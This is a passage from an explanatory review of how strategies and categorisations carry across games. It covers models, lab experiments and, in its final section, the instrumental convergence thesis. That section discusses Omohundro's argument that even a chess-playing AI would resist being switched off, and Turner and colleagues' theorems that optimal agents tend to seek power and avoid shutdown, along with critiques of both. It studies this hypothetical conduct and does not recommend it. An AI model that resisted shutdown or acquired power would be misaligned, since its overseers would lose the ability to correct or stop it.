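Under the third rule, the average payoff was about 0.284, compared with a maximum of 0.25 under perfect discrimination. Two players who have just cooperated earn 1/2 each, which is never below average for their category, so they don't look for successful defectors to copy. Players who have both defected earn 0, see that cooperators did better, and raise their thresholds. When LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd kept replacing part of the population with newcomers who had random thresholds, the shared threshold settled around 0.7, and players cooperated in about 40% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

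These thresholds are not equilibria. A player who dropped from 0.567 to 0.5, for example, would gain about 0.002 per game. The rule works because satisfied players don't look for that gain. Which rule players follow determines whether they get the best result or the worst, and the simulations don't establish which one real people follow.

### Players who share a frame

Two pairs of players with the same goals can get very different results from the same set of games if they categorize the games differently. Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien study this in *What situation is this?* (2017), using games that combine common and opposed interests. With probability p the players' interests coincide, and each gets a if both cooperate, −a if both compete, and 0 otherwise. With probability 1 − p their interests are opposed, and a player who competes takes z from one who cooperates, while equal moves yield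 nothing. The players know p, a and z but have to move before learning which case applies.

Let π = a/(a + z), the relative size of the common stake. Cooperation is dominant if π + p is above 1. Otherwise competing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When π and p are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, fully informed players average 1/3.

Now suppose both players notice only whether each number is high or low, with the same cut-off x for both. They cooperate if both numbers are high and compete if both are low. If one is high and the other low, they should cooperate when x is above 1/2, which gives an average payoff of 1/2 − x⁴. They should compete when x is below 1/2, which gives an average of (1 − x²)² − 1/2.

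A pair with a cut-off of 0.51 therefore averages 0.43, better than with full information, while a pair with a cut-off of 0.49 averages 0.08. Gibbons and colleagues call the first effect a fog of cooperation and the second a fog of conflict. Both pairs act rationally on what they perceive. In repeated play with a given discount factor, some frames still allow higher payoffs than full information does, and others allow lower ones.

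Gibbons and colleagues assume that both players have the same frame, perhaps because they come from the same culture. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd's model gives some idea of what happens when the players' frames differ. In the games that the two classify differently, one cooperates and the other defects.

### The cost of telling games apart

So far, telling games apart has taken no effort. In the basic model, if everyone else cooperates in stag hunts and defects in prisoner's dilemmas, a player who can't tell the two apart does best to cooperate everywhere when p, the share of stag hunts, is above 2/3 and to defect everywhere when it is below. Compared with a player who can tell them apart, this player loses an average of 2(1 − p) per encounter in the first case and p in the second. When p is only 0.05, learning to recognise stag hunts is worth 0.05 per encounter, so a rational player may well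 skip the effort and treat rare games like common ones.

Larry Samuelson (2001) gave an early model of this kind. As Heller and Winter summarise it, players with limited cognitive resources group different bargaining games together so that they can devote more thought to competitive tournaments. The grouping produces odd behaviour in one game but allows better behaviour in another.

*Learning across games* (Mengel, 2012) models players who simultaneously learn how to categorise games and which moves to play, with a larger penalty for finer categories. Mengel finds that this can destabilise even a strict equilibrium, in which any player who changes moves alone does worse. This can happen however small the penalties are, and even if players end up distinguishing all the games.

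The basic model suggests that even a small penalty for telling games apart can make cooperation harder to reach. Two players who defect in every game gain nothing from telling the games apart, so they have a reason to stop if it lowers their payoffs at all. Once they stop, if fewer than half the games are stag hunts, they can't reach an equilibrium with cooperation unless they first relearn the distinction, which is of no use to them while they both still defect in every game.

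Philippe Jehiel (2005) proposed a different kind of grouping, in which players group their expectations, not their own moves. They sort the points at which an opponent acts into "analogy classes" and best-reply to the opponent's average behaviour in each class. In the basic model, such a player knows which game is being played but knows only how often others cooperate overall. If the others cooperate only in stag hunts, that average is p. The player will then cooperate in a stag hunt only if p is at least 2/3, even though the partner is certain to cooperate there.

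Grouping expectations can therefore stop players from cooperating in the stag hunts, but it can't get them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemmas, because defecting is the best move there whatever they expect the other player to do. Players will cooperate in those games only if they group their moves.

### Evolution in mixed environments

Natural selection also acts on behaviour across all the games an organism plays. In *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, Zollman (2008) found that fair behaviour was more likely to evolve in a combination of two bargaining games, the ultimatum game and the Nash bargaining game, than in either one alone. In the Nash bargaining game, both players make a demand at the same time and get what they asked for only if the demands are compatible. A model of a single game can therefore understate how easily fairness evolves, although the result concerns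 one pair of games and doesn't imply that mixtures favour fairness in general.

Félix Geoffroy and Jean-Baptiste André (2021) modelled the evolution of strategies that carry over between contexts, focusing on cooperation in one class of games. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, extend this approach to preferences, including hostile ones, about other people's payoffs. They argue that a strategy that is simple in each game may add up to a complex one over a lifetime if every game needs its own version.

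Their main example is a game in which each player chooses a number a and player i's payoff is

uᵢ = aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ).

The constant m is positive, and κ sets how one player's choice affects the other. A higher number helps the other player if κ is positive and harms them if κ is negative. Each player maximises uᵢ + αuⱼ, where α is the weight on the other's payoff. Earlier work had shown that if players know each other's weights and always best-reply, the only evolutionarily stable weight is α = κ/(2 − κ).

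With m = 1, this gives:

| κ | Stable weight α | Payoff to each | Payoff if both were selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.469 | 0.444 |
| −1 | −1/3 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

The stable preference is mildly altruistic in the first case and spiteful in the second, and spite leaves both players worse off. Either preference can be stable because the other player sees it and responds differently.

DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this result excludes players who commit to a fixed number. If evolution can also produce such players, the altruistic or spiteful weight is no longer the only stable outcome. If reasoning about the other player also lowers a player's payoff, then the only stable strategy in a single game is the fixed number that selfish players would choose in equilibrium, and concern for others disappears.

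A general preference can return when there are many games. A player with fixed moves needs a separate number for each game, while a player with a preference needs only one weight and the ability to work out what it implies in each game. As a rough illustration, suppose each stored number carries a penalty of k and the ability to reason carries a penalty of c. The total penalty is then nk for fixed moves in n games and k + c for a general preference, which is smaller when (n − 1)k exceeds c. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, a large enough penalty on game-specific numbers led the population to a general preference with a nonzero weight.

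They assume that players know each other's preferences, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption, since players often have reason to misrepresent their own. The general preference that evolved ranged from altruistic to spiteful, depending on the mixture of games.

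## Evidence that players carry strategies from one game to another

Players who put different games in the same category sometimes do better than players who tell them apart. Experiments can show whether people carry behaviour from one game to another, but the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose someone plays a stag hunt game for an hour with reliable partners, then cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They might be repeating an action that worked before, or they might have come to believe that people generally cooperate. They might have learned a way of reasoning, such as working out what their partner wants before moving. Or they might be cooperating out of habit, without considering the payoff.

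An experimenter can separate these explanations by choice of the second game. If it has a different best move, a player who repeats the old one will do badly, while a player who has learned how to reason about the game may adapt. If the opponents' payoffs change, a player who relies on old beliefs will mispredict what the opponents do. The dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, requires no strategic reasoning because the recipient can't respond. If people give more in it after one kind of game than after another, the likely cause is a habit or a change in what they want.

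### Learning to anticipate an opponent

In *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2004) changed the opponents' payoffs in a signalling game, where one player has private information and the other tries to infer it from what the first player does. In their game, an established firm has either high or low costs, with equal probability, and chooses an output from 1 to 7. A potential rival sees the output but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. Entering is profitable only against a high-cost firm. If the rival's decision didn't matter, a high-cost firm would choose 2 and a low-cost firm would choose 4.

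The experiment had two versions of this game. In the first, a rival who can't tell the two types of firm apart expects 250 from staying out and 187 from entering, so a high-cost firm can keep the rival out by choosing an output of 4 and passing for a low-cost firm. In the second, such a rival expects 250 from staying out and 350 from entering, so a high-cost firm can't keep it out this way. The low-cost firm has to prove that its costs are low by choosing 6, an output that a high-cost firm would lose too much by copying. In both versions the firm tries to convince the rival that its costs are low, but the type of firm that has to do this and the output it has to choose are different.

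Participants took turns playing the firm and the rival. Among those who had practised the first version, low-cost firms chose more than 4 only 5.2% of the time just before the rivals' payoffs changed, and 25.7% of the time in the first 12 rounds afterwards. Beginners who started with the second version did so only 8.5% of the time in their first 12 rounds. The difference remained statistically significant after Cooper and Kagel allowed for how often rivals entered.

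Repeating an old action can't explain this, because the players had hardly ever used the action before. Old beliefs can't explain it either. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning, a player treats opponents' past moves as a fixed distribution and chooses a best reply to it. Such a player wouldn't expect rivals to behave differently until they had done so, and would start the second version no better than a beginner. Cooper and Kagel fit the data better with a model in which some players predict rivals' moves from the rivals' payoffs. They estimated that the share of these players rose from 18.8% in the first session to 32.4% when people came back for a second.

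Players had more trouble with a switch that seemed easier. In another experiment, with 131 people, half switched between choosing an output and choosing a price. Cooper and Kagel had rescaled the payoffs and flipped the table, but in theory the game was the same. Before the switch, the share of low-cost firms making the strategic choice rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points each time people played that role. It fell by 3.1 points on the first play after the switch, then began rising again. Those who switched did far better than beginners but never caught up with those who hadn't switched.

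Cooper and Kagel also describe earlier work on auctions for an item that is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. The bidder who overestimates the value most tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin found in 1986 that bidders who had learned to avoid the curse in groups of three or four fell victim to it again in groups of six or seven. They seem to have learned roughly how much to bid in a small group, but not why it was wise to bid less. The study had no comparison group of beginners, so the bidders' experience may still have helped somewhat.

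### Labels and teams

The participants who adapted well when the rivals' payoffs changed had read about firms, costs and entry. Economists usually prefer abstract labels so that wording doesn't influence behaviour. *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning* (Cooper and Kagel, 2007) compared groups given the same meaningful labels with groups who played as "A1", "A2" and "B", under the same payoffs and procedures.

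After the switch, low-cost firms made the strategic choice 35% of the time with meaningful labels and 7% with abstract ones. People who had practised the first version did worse than beginners when the labels were abstract, but better when they were meaningful. In the first block of rounds, this advantage was no longer statistically significant once Cooper and Kagel controlled for how often rivals entered, but it was significant in the next two blocks.

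They relate this to a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 10% choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when it is about something familiar. Words like "firm" and "enter" may similarly help a player imagine the decision from the rival's side.

Familiar words can also make it harder to carry a strategy to a new game. When people moved from the output game to the price game and the labels changed to match, the share of low-cost firms making the strategic choice barely changed, from 38.5% to 39.1%. The share kept growing among people whose abstract labels stayed the same. The effect was modest, and it was not statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for people in the same session influencing each other, though an earlier experiment at another university had given similar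 results.

Two-person teams, whose members could send each other messages, did not have this trouble. Low-cost teams made the strategic choice 94% of the time before the move from outputs to prices and 99% after it. They had so little left to learn that a pause in learning could hardly have shown up, but their play could have become less strategic and did not. Half of the 34 teams discussed the altered layout in their messages, and most of the others made the right choice immediately without mentioning it.

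A two-person team could do well just because either member might understand the game. If a person working alone has probability p of solving a problem, at least one of two people will solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². With p = 0.4, this is 0.64. The teams matched this benchmark in their first block of rounds and beat it afterwards, so discussing the game seems to have helped beyond the advantage of having two people.

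### A different game every round

In *An Experiment on Learning in a Multiple Games Environment*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had participants play a randomly drawn game in each of 100 rounds. Participants extrapolated from one game to another and learned to play strategically equivalent games in the same way. Play generally reached equilibrium if there were only a few different games or if players received explicit information about their opponents' behaviour, but otherwise settled into a different pattern.

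Grimm and Mengel could explain every pattern of choices, including the departures from equilibrium, by supposing that people grouped either their moves or their expectations across games. Finer groupings best fitted the equilibrium choices. People who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, chose equilibrium moves more often.

An experiment by Huck, Jehiel and Rutter gives more direct evidence on beliefs. As Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, participants played one of two games in each round, and some received only combined figures for how opponents had behaved across both. Their choices fitted Jehiel's theory that players respond to their opponents' average behaviour. These players carried expectations from one game to the other because their feedback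 didn't separate the two.

### Habits of cooperation

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had one group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation could be an equilibrium, and another group play ones in which it couldn't. The first group then gave more in a dictator game. Peysakhovich and Rand think that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a rule of thumb, and keep following it even when it doesn't benefit them. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) likewise found that people gave more after a group game in which a central authority punished those who contributed too little than after the same game without punishment.

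*Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games Played in the Laboratory* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018) followed this up with 168 people. Everyone played a set of long games and a set of short games, half starting with the long ones, with a dictator game before and after. The payoffs were T=5, R=4, P=1 and S=0. In the long games, the chance of another round was 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. In the short games it was 1/8, so most matches lasted one round. With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/4, so it is an equilibrium in the long games but not the short ones.

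| Order of play | Given before, out of 100 | Given after |
|---|---|---|
| Long games, then short | 25.25 | 19.58 |
| Short games, then long | 24.62 | 18.95 |

Giving in the dictator game fell by 5.67 in both orders, so the follow-up did not reproduce the earlier effect. It wasn't a direct replication, because nobody played only one kind of game. Arechar and colleagues suggest that bad experiences in the short games may have outweighed good ones in the long games. They also point out that people in the original study cooperated about 90% of the time in their long games, while people in the follow-up cooperated only about 55% of the time, which may not be enough to form a habit. No group skipped the repeated games, so some of the fall may have come from playing the dictator game a second time.

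People cooperate at the start of short repeated games whether or not they have played long ones first. When people moved from short games to long ones, cooperation jumped from 18% in the last round to 55% in the next. When they moved from long to short, it only slipped from 48% to 40%, and then declined as they gained experience. But people who played the short games first started them at about the same level as those who came from long games, and also cooperated less and less, so playing the long games can't have caused the early cooperation. Arechar and colleagues think people may bring the habit of cooperating from daily life, where most relationships last, but they concede that people may instead play at random until they understand a new game.

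Most participants adapted to whichever game they were in. Constant defection was the best description of about 90% of them in the short games, in either order, and of about a third in the long games. Having played the short games first did affect how people reciprocated in the long ones:

| Strategy in the long games | Long games first | Long games second |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 35% | 28% |
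| Grim trigger | 26% | 8% |
| Tit for tat | 23% | 47% |

The people who had already played the short games were more forgiving, perhaps because they had seen how little mutual defection earns, or because they had defected so often themselves. The experience changed how they responded to a defection, which is hard to describe as a habit of cooperating or defecting.

Some of the link between cooperating and giving may also come from stable differences between people. The 70% who gave something in the first dictator game, before playing any repeated games, later cooperated more than the rest in the short games. They did not cooperate more in the long games, where self-interest is reason enough to cooperate.

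Duffy and Ochs (2009) had people play repeatedly with one partner and then with a new partner each time. Cooperation built up in the fixed pairs and soon disappeared after the switch. People who began with changing partners and then switched to a fixed one started cooperating at once. In a study by Fonseca and Normann (2012), participants played competing firms that could profit by keeping prices high. When they could not communicate, they were much better at this if they had been able to communicate earlier.

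Bruin, Dekker and Groot (2019), in *Dynamic influences on cooperation in a social dilemma*, found a more durable effect. Pairs played a series of games in which a joint project succeeded only if they contributed enough between them, and they could chat throughout. People who started with a single partner did better than those who kept changing partners, and they went on cooperating when they were later matched with a new stranger each time. When a later project required larger contributions, they gradually became more competitive. The chat may account for some of the difference from Duffy and Ochs's result, since people could tell a new partner what they intended to do.

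### Two games at the same time

When people play games in sequence, an effect of the earlier game is hard to distinguish from an effect of practice. Bednar and colleagues avoided this problem by having people play two games at once, each with a different partner. The table gives the payoffs for the four games they used, in this report's notation, where "defect" means the action that is dominant in a single play.

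| Game | T | R | P | S | Best pattern for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 9 | 7 | 10 | 2 | both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | both cooperate |
| Strong alternation | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 | take turns |
| Weak alternation | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | take turns |

Taking turns earns players an average of 9 in strong alternation, compared with 7 from mutual cooperation. In weak alternation it earns them only 7.5, so they gain little by arranging to take turns.

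The experiment involved 212 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan; 48 played a single game and 164 played two, for at least 200 rounds. In the three harder games, pairs reached the best pattern 54% of the time when they played one game and 36% when they played two. Divided attention alone could explain that drop, but the mistakes people made also depended on what the other game was.

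- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defected in 46% of rounds if their other game was self-interest, and in 23% if it was strong alternation.
- They took turns in 5% of rounds if the other game was self-interest, and in 21% if it was strong alternation.
- In weak alternation, both players cooperated in 31% of rounds if the other game was the prisoner's dilemma, and in 11% if it was strong alternation.

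In each case, people did more of what works in their other game. Mental overload can't easily explain why people defected more when their other game was self-interest, because self-interest was the easiest of the four games. People who played it on its own took 0.62 seconds per round, compared with 2.72 for strong alternation. People seem to have carried over a pattern of action, since their partners in the two games were different people and they had no reason to expect the same behaviour from both.

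The evidence is stronger for weak alternation than for the prisoner's dilemma, where it is suggestive. The result for weak alternation had a p-value of 0.022 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the companion game had no effect), while both results for the prisoner's dilemma had p-values of 0.10. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for differences in the predicted direction. Most combinations of games provided only six independent groups, because players who meet affect each other's choices.

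To predict which behaviour would spread, Bednar and colleagues measured how varied the outcomes of each game were when people played it alone. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of rounds that ended in each of the four possible outcomes, the entropy of the game is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of a game's outcomes is 0 if every round ends the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. The self-interest game had an entropy of 0.02, the prisoner's dilemma and strong alternation games 1.68 each, and the weak alternation game 1.98. The published version of the study, *Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2012), reports that the usual strategies from low-entropy games tended to spread to high-entropy games, but not the other way round.

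A game can have high entropy even when everyone's behaviour is easy to predict. If three pairs always cooperate and three always defect, the game has an entropy of 1. A pair that takes turns perfectly also has an entropy of 1. The pairs who played weak alternation alone had individual entropies as low as 0.44. Two of the six mostly took turns, two cooperated and one ended up defecting. The measure may work because it is high in games with no obvious convention, where people have most reason to borrow one from elsewhere.

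Bednar and colleagues found similar one-way effects in other people's experiments. Savikhin and Sheremeta had people simultaneously play a competitive lottery and a game of contributing to a common fund. Cooperation in the fund game, which had lower entropy, reduced overbidding in the lottery, but the lottery had no effect on contributions. Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter had people play two identical games with different opponents and found no spillover, which also fits because identical games have equal entropy.

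### Why linking games might help

In Bednar and colleagues' experiment, a pattern of play that suited one game usually lowered payoffs in the other. Players may also link two games on purpose, by making their move in one depend on what happened in the other. Linkage is most useful when both games are with the same partner, because a player can then punish a defection in one game by defecting in both.

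Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied firms that compete in several markets. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) summarises two results from that study. First, players who follow an equilibrium in each game separately are also in equilibrium in the combined game. Second, if the games are identical and symmetric, with the same partner in each, full cooperation is possible in the combined game only if it is possible in each game alone.

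Linking two games helps sustain cooperation only if the games differ, as donation games illustrate. In a donation game, cooperating means giving up c so that the other player gets b. If both players use grim trigger and have discount factor δ, cooperating forever is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ), while defecting earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δb ≥ c. When players link two games and punish any defection in both, they can sustain cooperation in both if δ times the total b is at least the total c. Suppose c is 2 in both games, and b is 4 in the "high" game and 3 in the "low" game.

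| Arrangement | Condition | Lowest δ that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| High game alone | 4δ ≥ 2 | 0.50 |
| Low game alone | 3δ ≥ 2 | 0.67 |
| Both games linked | 7δ ≥ 4 | 0.57 |

With δ = 0.6, players can't sustain cooperation in the low game by itself. They can if the games are linked, because a player who cheats in the low game also loses the more valuable cooperation in the high game. If both games had the same b, linking them wouldn't help, because the linked condition, 2δb ≥ 2c, is equivalent to δb ≥ c.

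This only shows that an equilibrium exists, and players still have to find it. Donahue and colleagues (2020) simulated players who learn while playing several games with the same partner. The players came to link their games, and cooperation increased. Reiter and colleagues (2018) modelled people who play with different partners and sometimes let what happens with one affect how they treat another. This "crosstalk" made cooperation harder to maintain, and players had to be more forgiving to keep it going.

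Rossetti and colleagues modeled people playing two games, either with the same partner or with different partners. The simulated players respond to what each partner did in the previous round and occasionally compare their strategy with a random alternative. When they had the same partner in both games, players learned to cooperate fully only if the partner had cooperated in both, and they cooperated more than players with a single game. When they had different partners, they cooperated less.

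The advantage of having the same partner depends on how people think. It grew when the simulated players sometimes confused the two games in memory, because a rule that requires cooperation in both games leads to the same choice even if players mix up which result came from which game. It shrank when players ignored how changing their strategy in one game would affect the other. When they did this enough, they cooperated less than they did with a single game.

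### What people did with linked games

Rossetti and colleagues tested the model on 316 students at the University of Exeter, using the payoffs in the table above. Some played one game, some played both games with the same partner, and some played both with different partners. There were at least 20 rounds, and after that a 50% chance of another each time. The students cooperated at these rates:

| | One game | Both games, same partner | Both games, different partners |
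|---|---|---|---|
| High game | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Low game | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Playing two games lowered cooperation whether or not the partner was the same, although the basic model had predicted an increase with the same partner. In the high game, both decreases were statistically significant. In the low game, the reported p-values are 0.056 with the same partner and 0.007 with different partners, so only the decrease with different partners was significant at the 0.05 level. The article's text instead describes the decrease with the same partner as the significant one.

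The students with the same partner did link the games, as the model had predicted. Rossetti and colleagues' regression gives these estimates of how likely people were to cooperate, depending on what they had received in the previous round:

| Move in the | Cooperation received in | Same partner | Different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High game | both games | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| High game | the high game only | 64.8% | 84.2% |
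| Low game | both games | 87.7% | 81.6% |
| Low game | the low game only | 44.5% | 72.3% |

When both games were played with the same partner, someone who defected only in the high game could expect the partner to cooperate in the low game less than half the time. In theory, this severe penalty should deter defection. But it also spreads a breakdown of cooperation from one game to the other, which is harmful if people defect for reasons that a threat doesn't affect, such as confusion or a wish to test the partner.

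Retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because some of the gap appeared in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate against. The students with different partners also cooperated just as little, even though they hardly linked the games. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may see playing two games at once as a different kind of situation from playing one. Bednar and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that a second game leaves people with less attention for working out how to cooperate in the first.

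The experiment also didn't closely match the equilibrium theory. From round 20 onwards, the chance of another round was one-half, which is too low for self-interested players to sustain cooperation in the low game alone. They would have reasoned backwards from there, as in a match with a known last round, and defected in that game from the start. But students who played only the low game cooperated 70% of the time, so they probably weren't relying on the threat of future punishment the way Bernheim and Whinston's firms do.

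Laferrière, Montez, Roux and Thöni (2024), in *Multigame contact: a double-edged sword for cooperation*, had also compared people who played two games with the same partner and people who played them with different partners. According to Rossetti and colleagues, the 2024 study too found similar overall rates of cooperation in the two cases. No group in it played a single game, however, so it can't show whether adding a second game lowers cooperation. Yang, Kawamura and Ogawa (2016) had already reported experimental evidence that contact in several markets inhibits cooperation.

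## Sub-goals that serve most final goals

People often carry habits and expectations from one game into another, even when the new game calls for something else. Sub-goals may also carry over between agents with unrelated final goals. For example, the wire agent and the orchard agent both need land, tools and the freedom to act. If some sub-goals help with nearly every final goal, an observer could predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal.

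### From Hobbes to Bostrom

Thomas Hobbes described power as such a sub-goal in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 10 he defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, which leaves open what the man considers good. Some powers are natural, such as strength and prudence. Others, which Hobbes called instrumental, include riches, reputation and friends, and people use them to get more power. In chapter 11 he attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Even someone content with moderate power, he argued, can't be sure of keeping it without acquiring more. This reason applies only to people who have rivals, so it wouldn't apply to a castaway alone on an island.

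John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His "primary goods" are things that a rational person wants whatever else he or she wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social basis of self-respect. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society or their own aims in life. They can still compare principles by the primary goods they would expect to have under each.

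Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods don't serve all plans of life equally well. Wealth and liberty are more useful to someone who wants to start a business than to someone who wants to live in a close religious community. Rawls later based the list of primary goods on what citizens need to live as free and equal persons, rather than on what helps with most goals.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some sub-goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's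 examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Most later writers group several of these under the term "power".

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this thesis combines the claim that certain things would help to achieve most final goals with the claim that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own argument. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may refuse something that would help with most of them.

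Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the claim about goals requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two accounts he examines supports the alarming versions of the claim. One of these accounts is based on probability. One difficulty with it is that whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose the wire agent has a 60% chance of meeting its target if it keeps its hillside, 10% if it loses the hillside, and 80% if it sells the hillside and buys a mine. Keeping the hillside promotes the goal compared with losing it, but not compared with selling it. To predict what the agent will do, one has to compare all its options.

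### Counting outcomes

Most formal arguments for convergence build on one simple calculation. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to outcome A, and the right branch lets the agent choose among B, C and D. An observer knows that the agent gives each outcome a utility, but has no reason to think that any outcome is more likely than another to get a high one. For the observer, each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the right branch is best with probability 3/4, ignoring ties.

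This doesn't depend on how the utilities are distributed. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest number on A, so the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. With n outcomes on the right instead of three, the probability of going right is n/(n + 1).

The calculation shows which branch is better but not by how much. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.5 on average and the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75. If going right also lowers the agent's utility by 0.25, whatever it chooses there, the probability that right is the better branch falls from 75% to about 50%.

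### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of counting to agents that keep moving. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to another state, possibly at random. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest discounted total of these numbers. Computer scientists call this setting a Markov decision process.

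Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this report's notation, with δ as the discount factor, the power of a state s is

power(s) = ((1 − δ)/δ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step.

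If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same random reward forever. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay there or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, since the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. If the agent can't stay in the neighbouring state and must return each time, the power is (2/3 + δ/2)/(1 + δ), or about 0.59 when δ = 0.9.

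These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If they all reward only the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that hold for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense. They take a reward function and all its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. "Most reward functions favour going right" means that in every such family, at least as many members favour right as favour left. This is weaker than the everyday sense of "most", because an even split also qualifies.

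The theorem applies when the right branch contains a copy of the left, so that with a suitable relabelling of states, the agent can do on the right everything it could have done on the left. The proof pairs up reward functions:

1. Match each state on the left with its counterpart on the right.
2. Take any reward function that favours left, and swap the rewards of all the matched states.
3. The new reward function favours right, because whatever made the left attractive is now available there.
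4. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different left-favouring functions can never turn into the same right-favouring one.

There must therefore be at least as many reward functions that favour the right branch as favour the left. The same pairing shows that the right branch has at least as much power as the left under most distributions of reward. The result about optimal actions also requires that the agent can't enter either branch by another route.

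Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents so patient that only their long-run average reward matters. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it tends not to end up in any one state if it could stay in others. Shutdown usually counts as a single state that leads nowhere else, so patient agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, running into the nearest ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. By contrast, an agent with δ = 0 looks only at the next state, so the number of options beyond it makes no difference.

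Moving to a position with more power can also be suboptimal for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 when rewards are independent and uniform. This can happen because power measures how well an agent does on average across goals, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals favour it.

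Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where each state has it doing something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of all the other places the agent could go, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with the fork, replacing A with 27 dreams would make the left branch best with probability 27/30, or 90%.

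Thorstad argues that either reply to this is awkward. If agents really would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much the same, counting states is little help in predicting what it will do. The second reply seems more plausible, and it also affects the 3/4 example. That figure depends on the assumption that an agent might value B, C and D quite differently. If the agent always gives all three the same utility, the right branch is best only half the time.

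### Agents that don't choose optimally

No real agent always finds the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't need optimal agents. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. Suppose each setting that leads to choice A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to choice B instead, and no two of these settings share any of those rearrangements. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. With n = 3, at least three-quarters of those that lead to A or B lead to B.

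Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable. A procedure can be retargetable without maximising anything. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and steers Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that steers into the ghost whatever its input is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The result also depends on whether the procedure assigns values to actions or to final outcomes. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. A procedure that assigns values to actions and picks the highest will choose a fatal one under at least four-fifths of the rearrangements of those values. A procedure that assigns values to final outcomes will usually climb down, and so keep the player alive, because almost all the outcomes can be reached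 only by climbing down.

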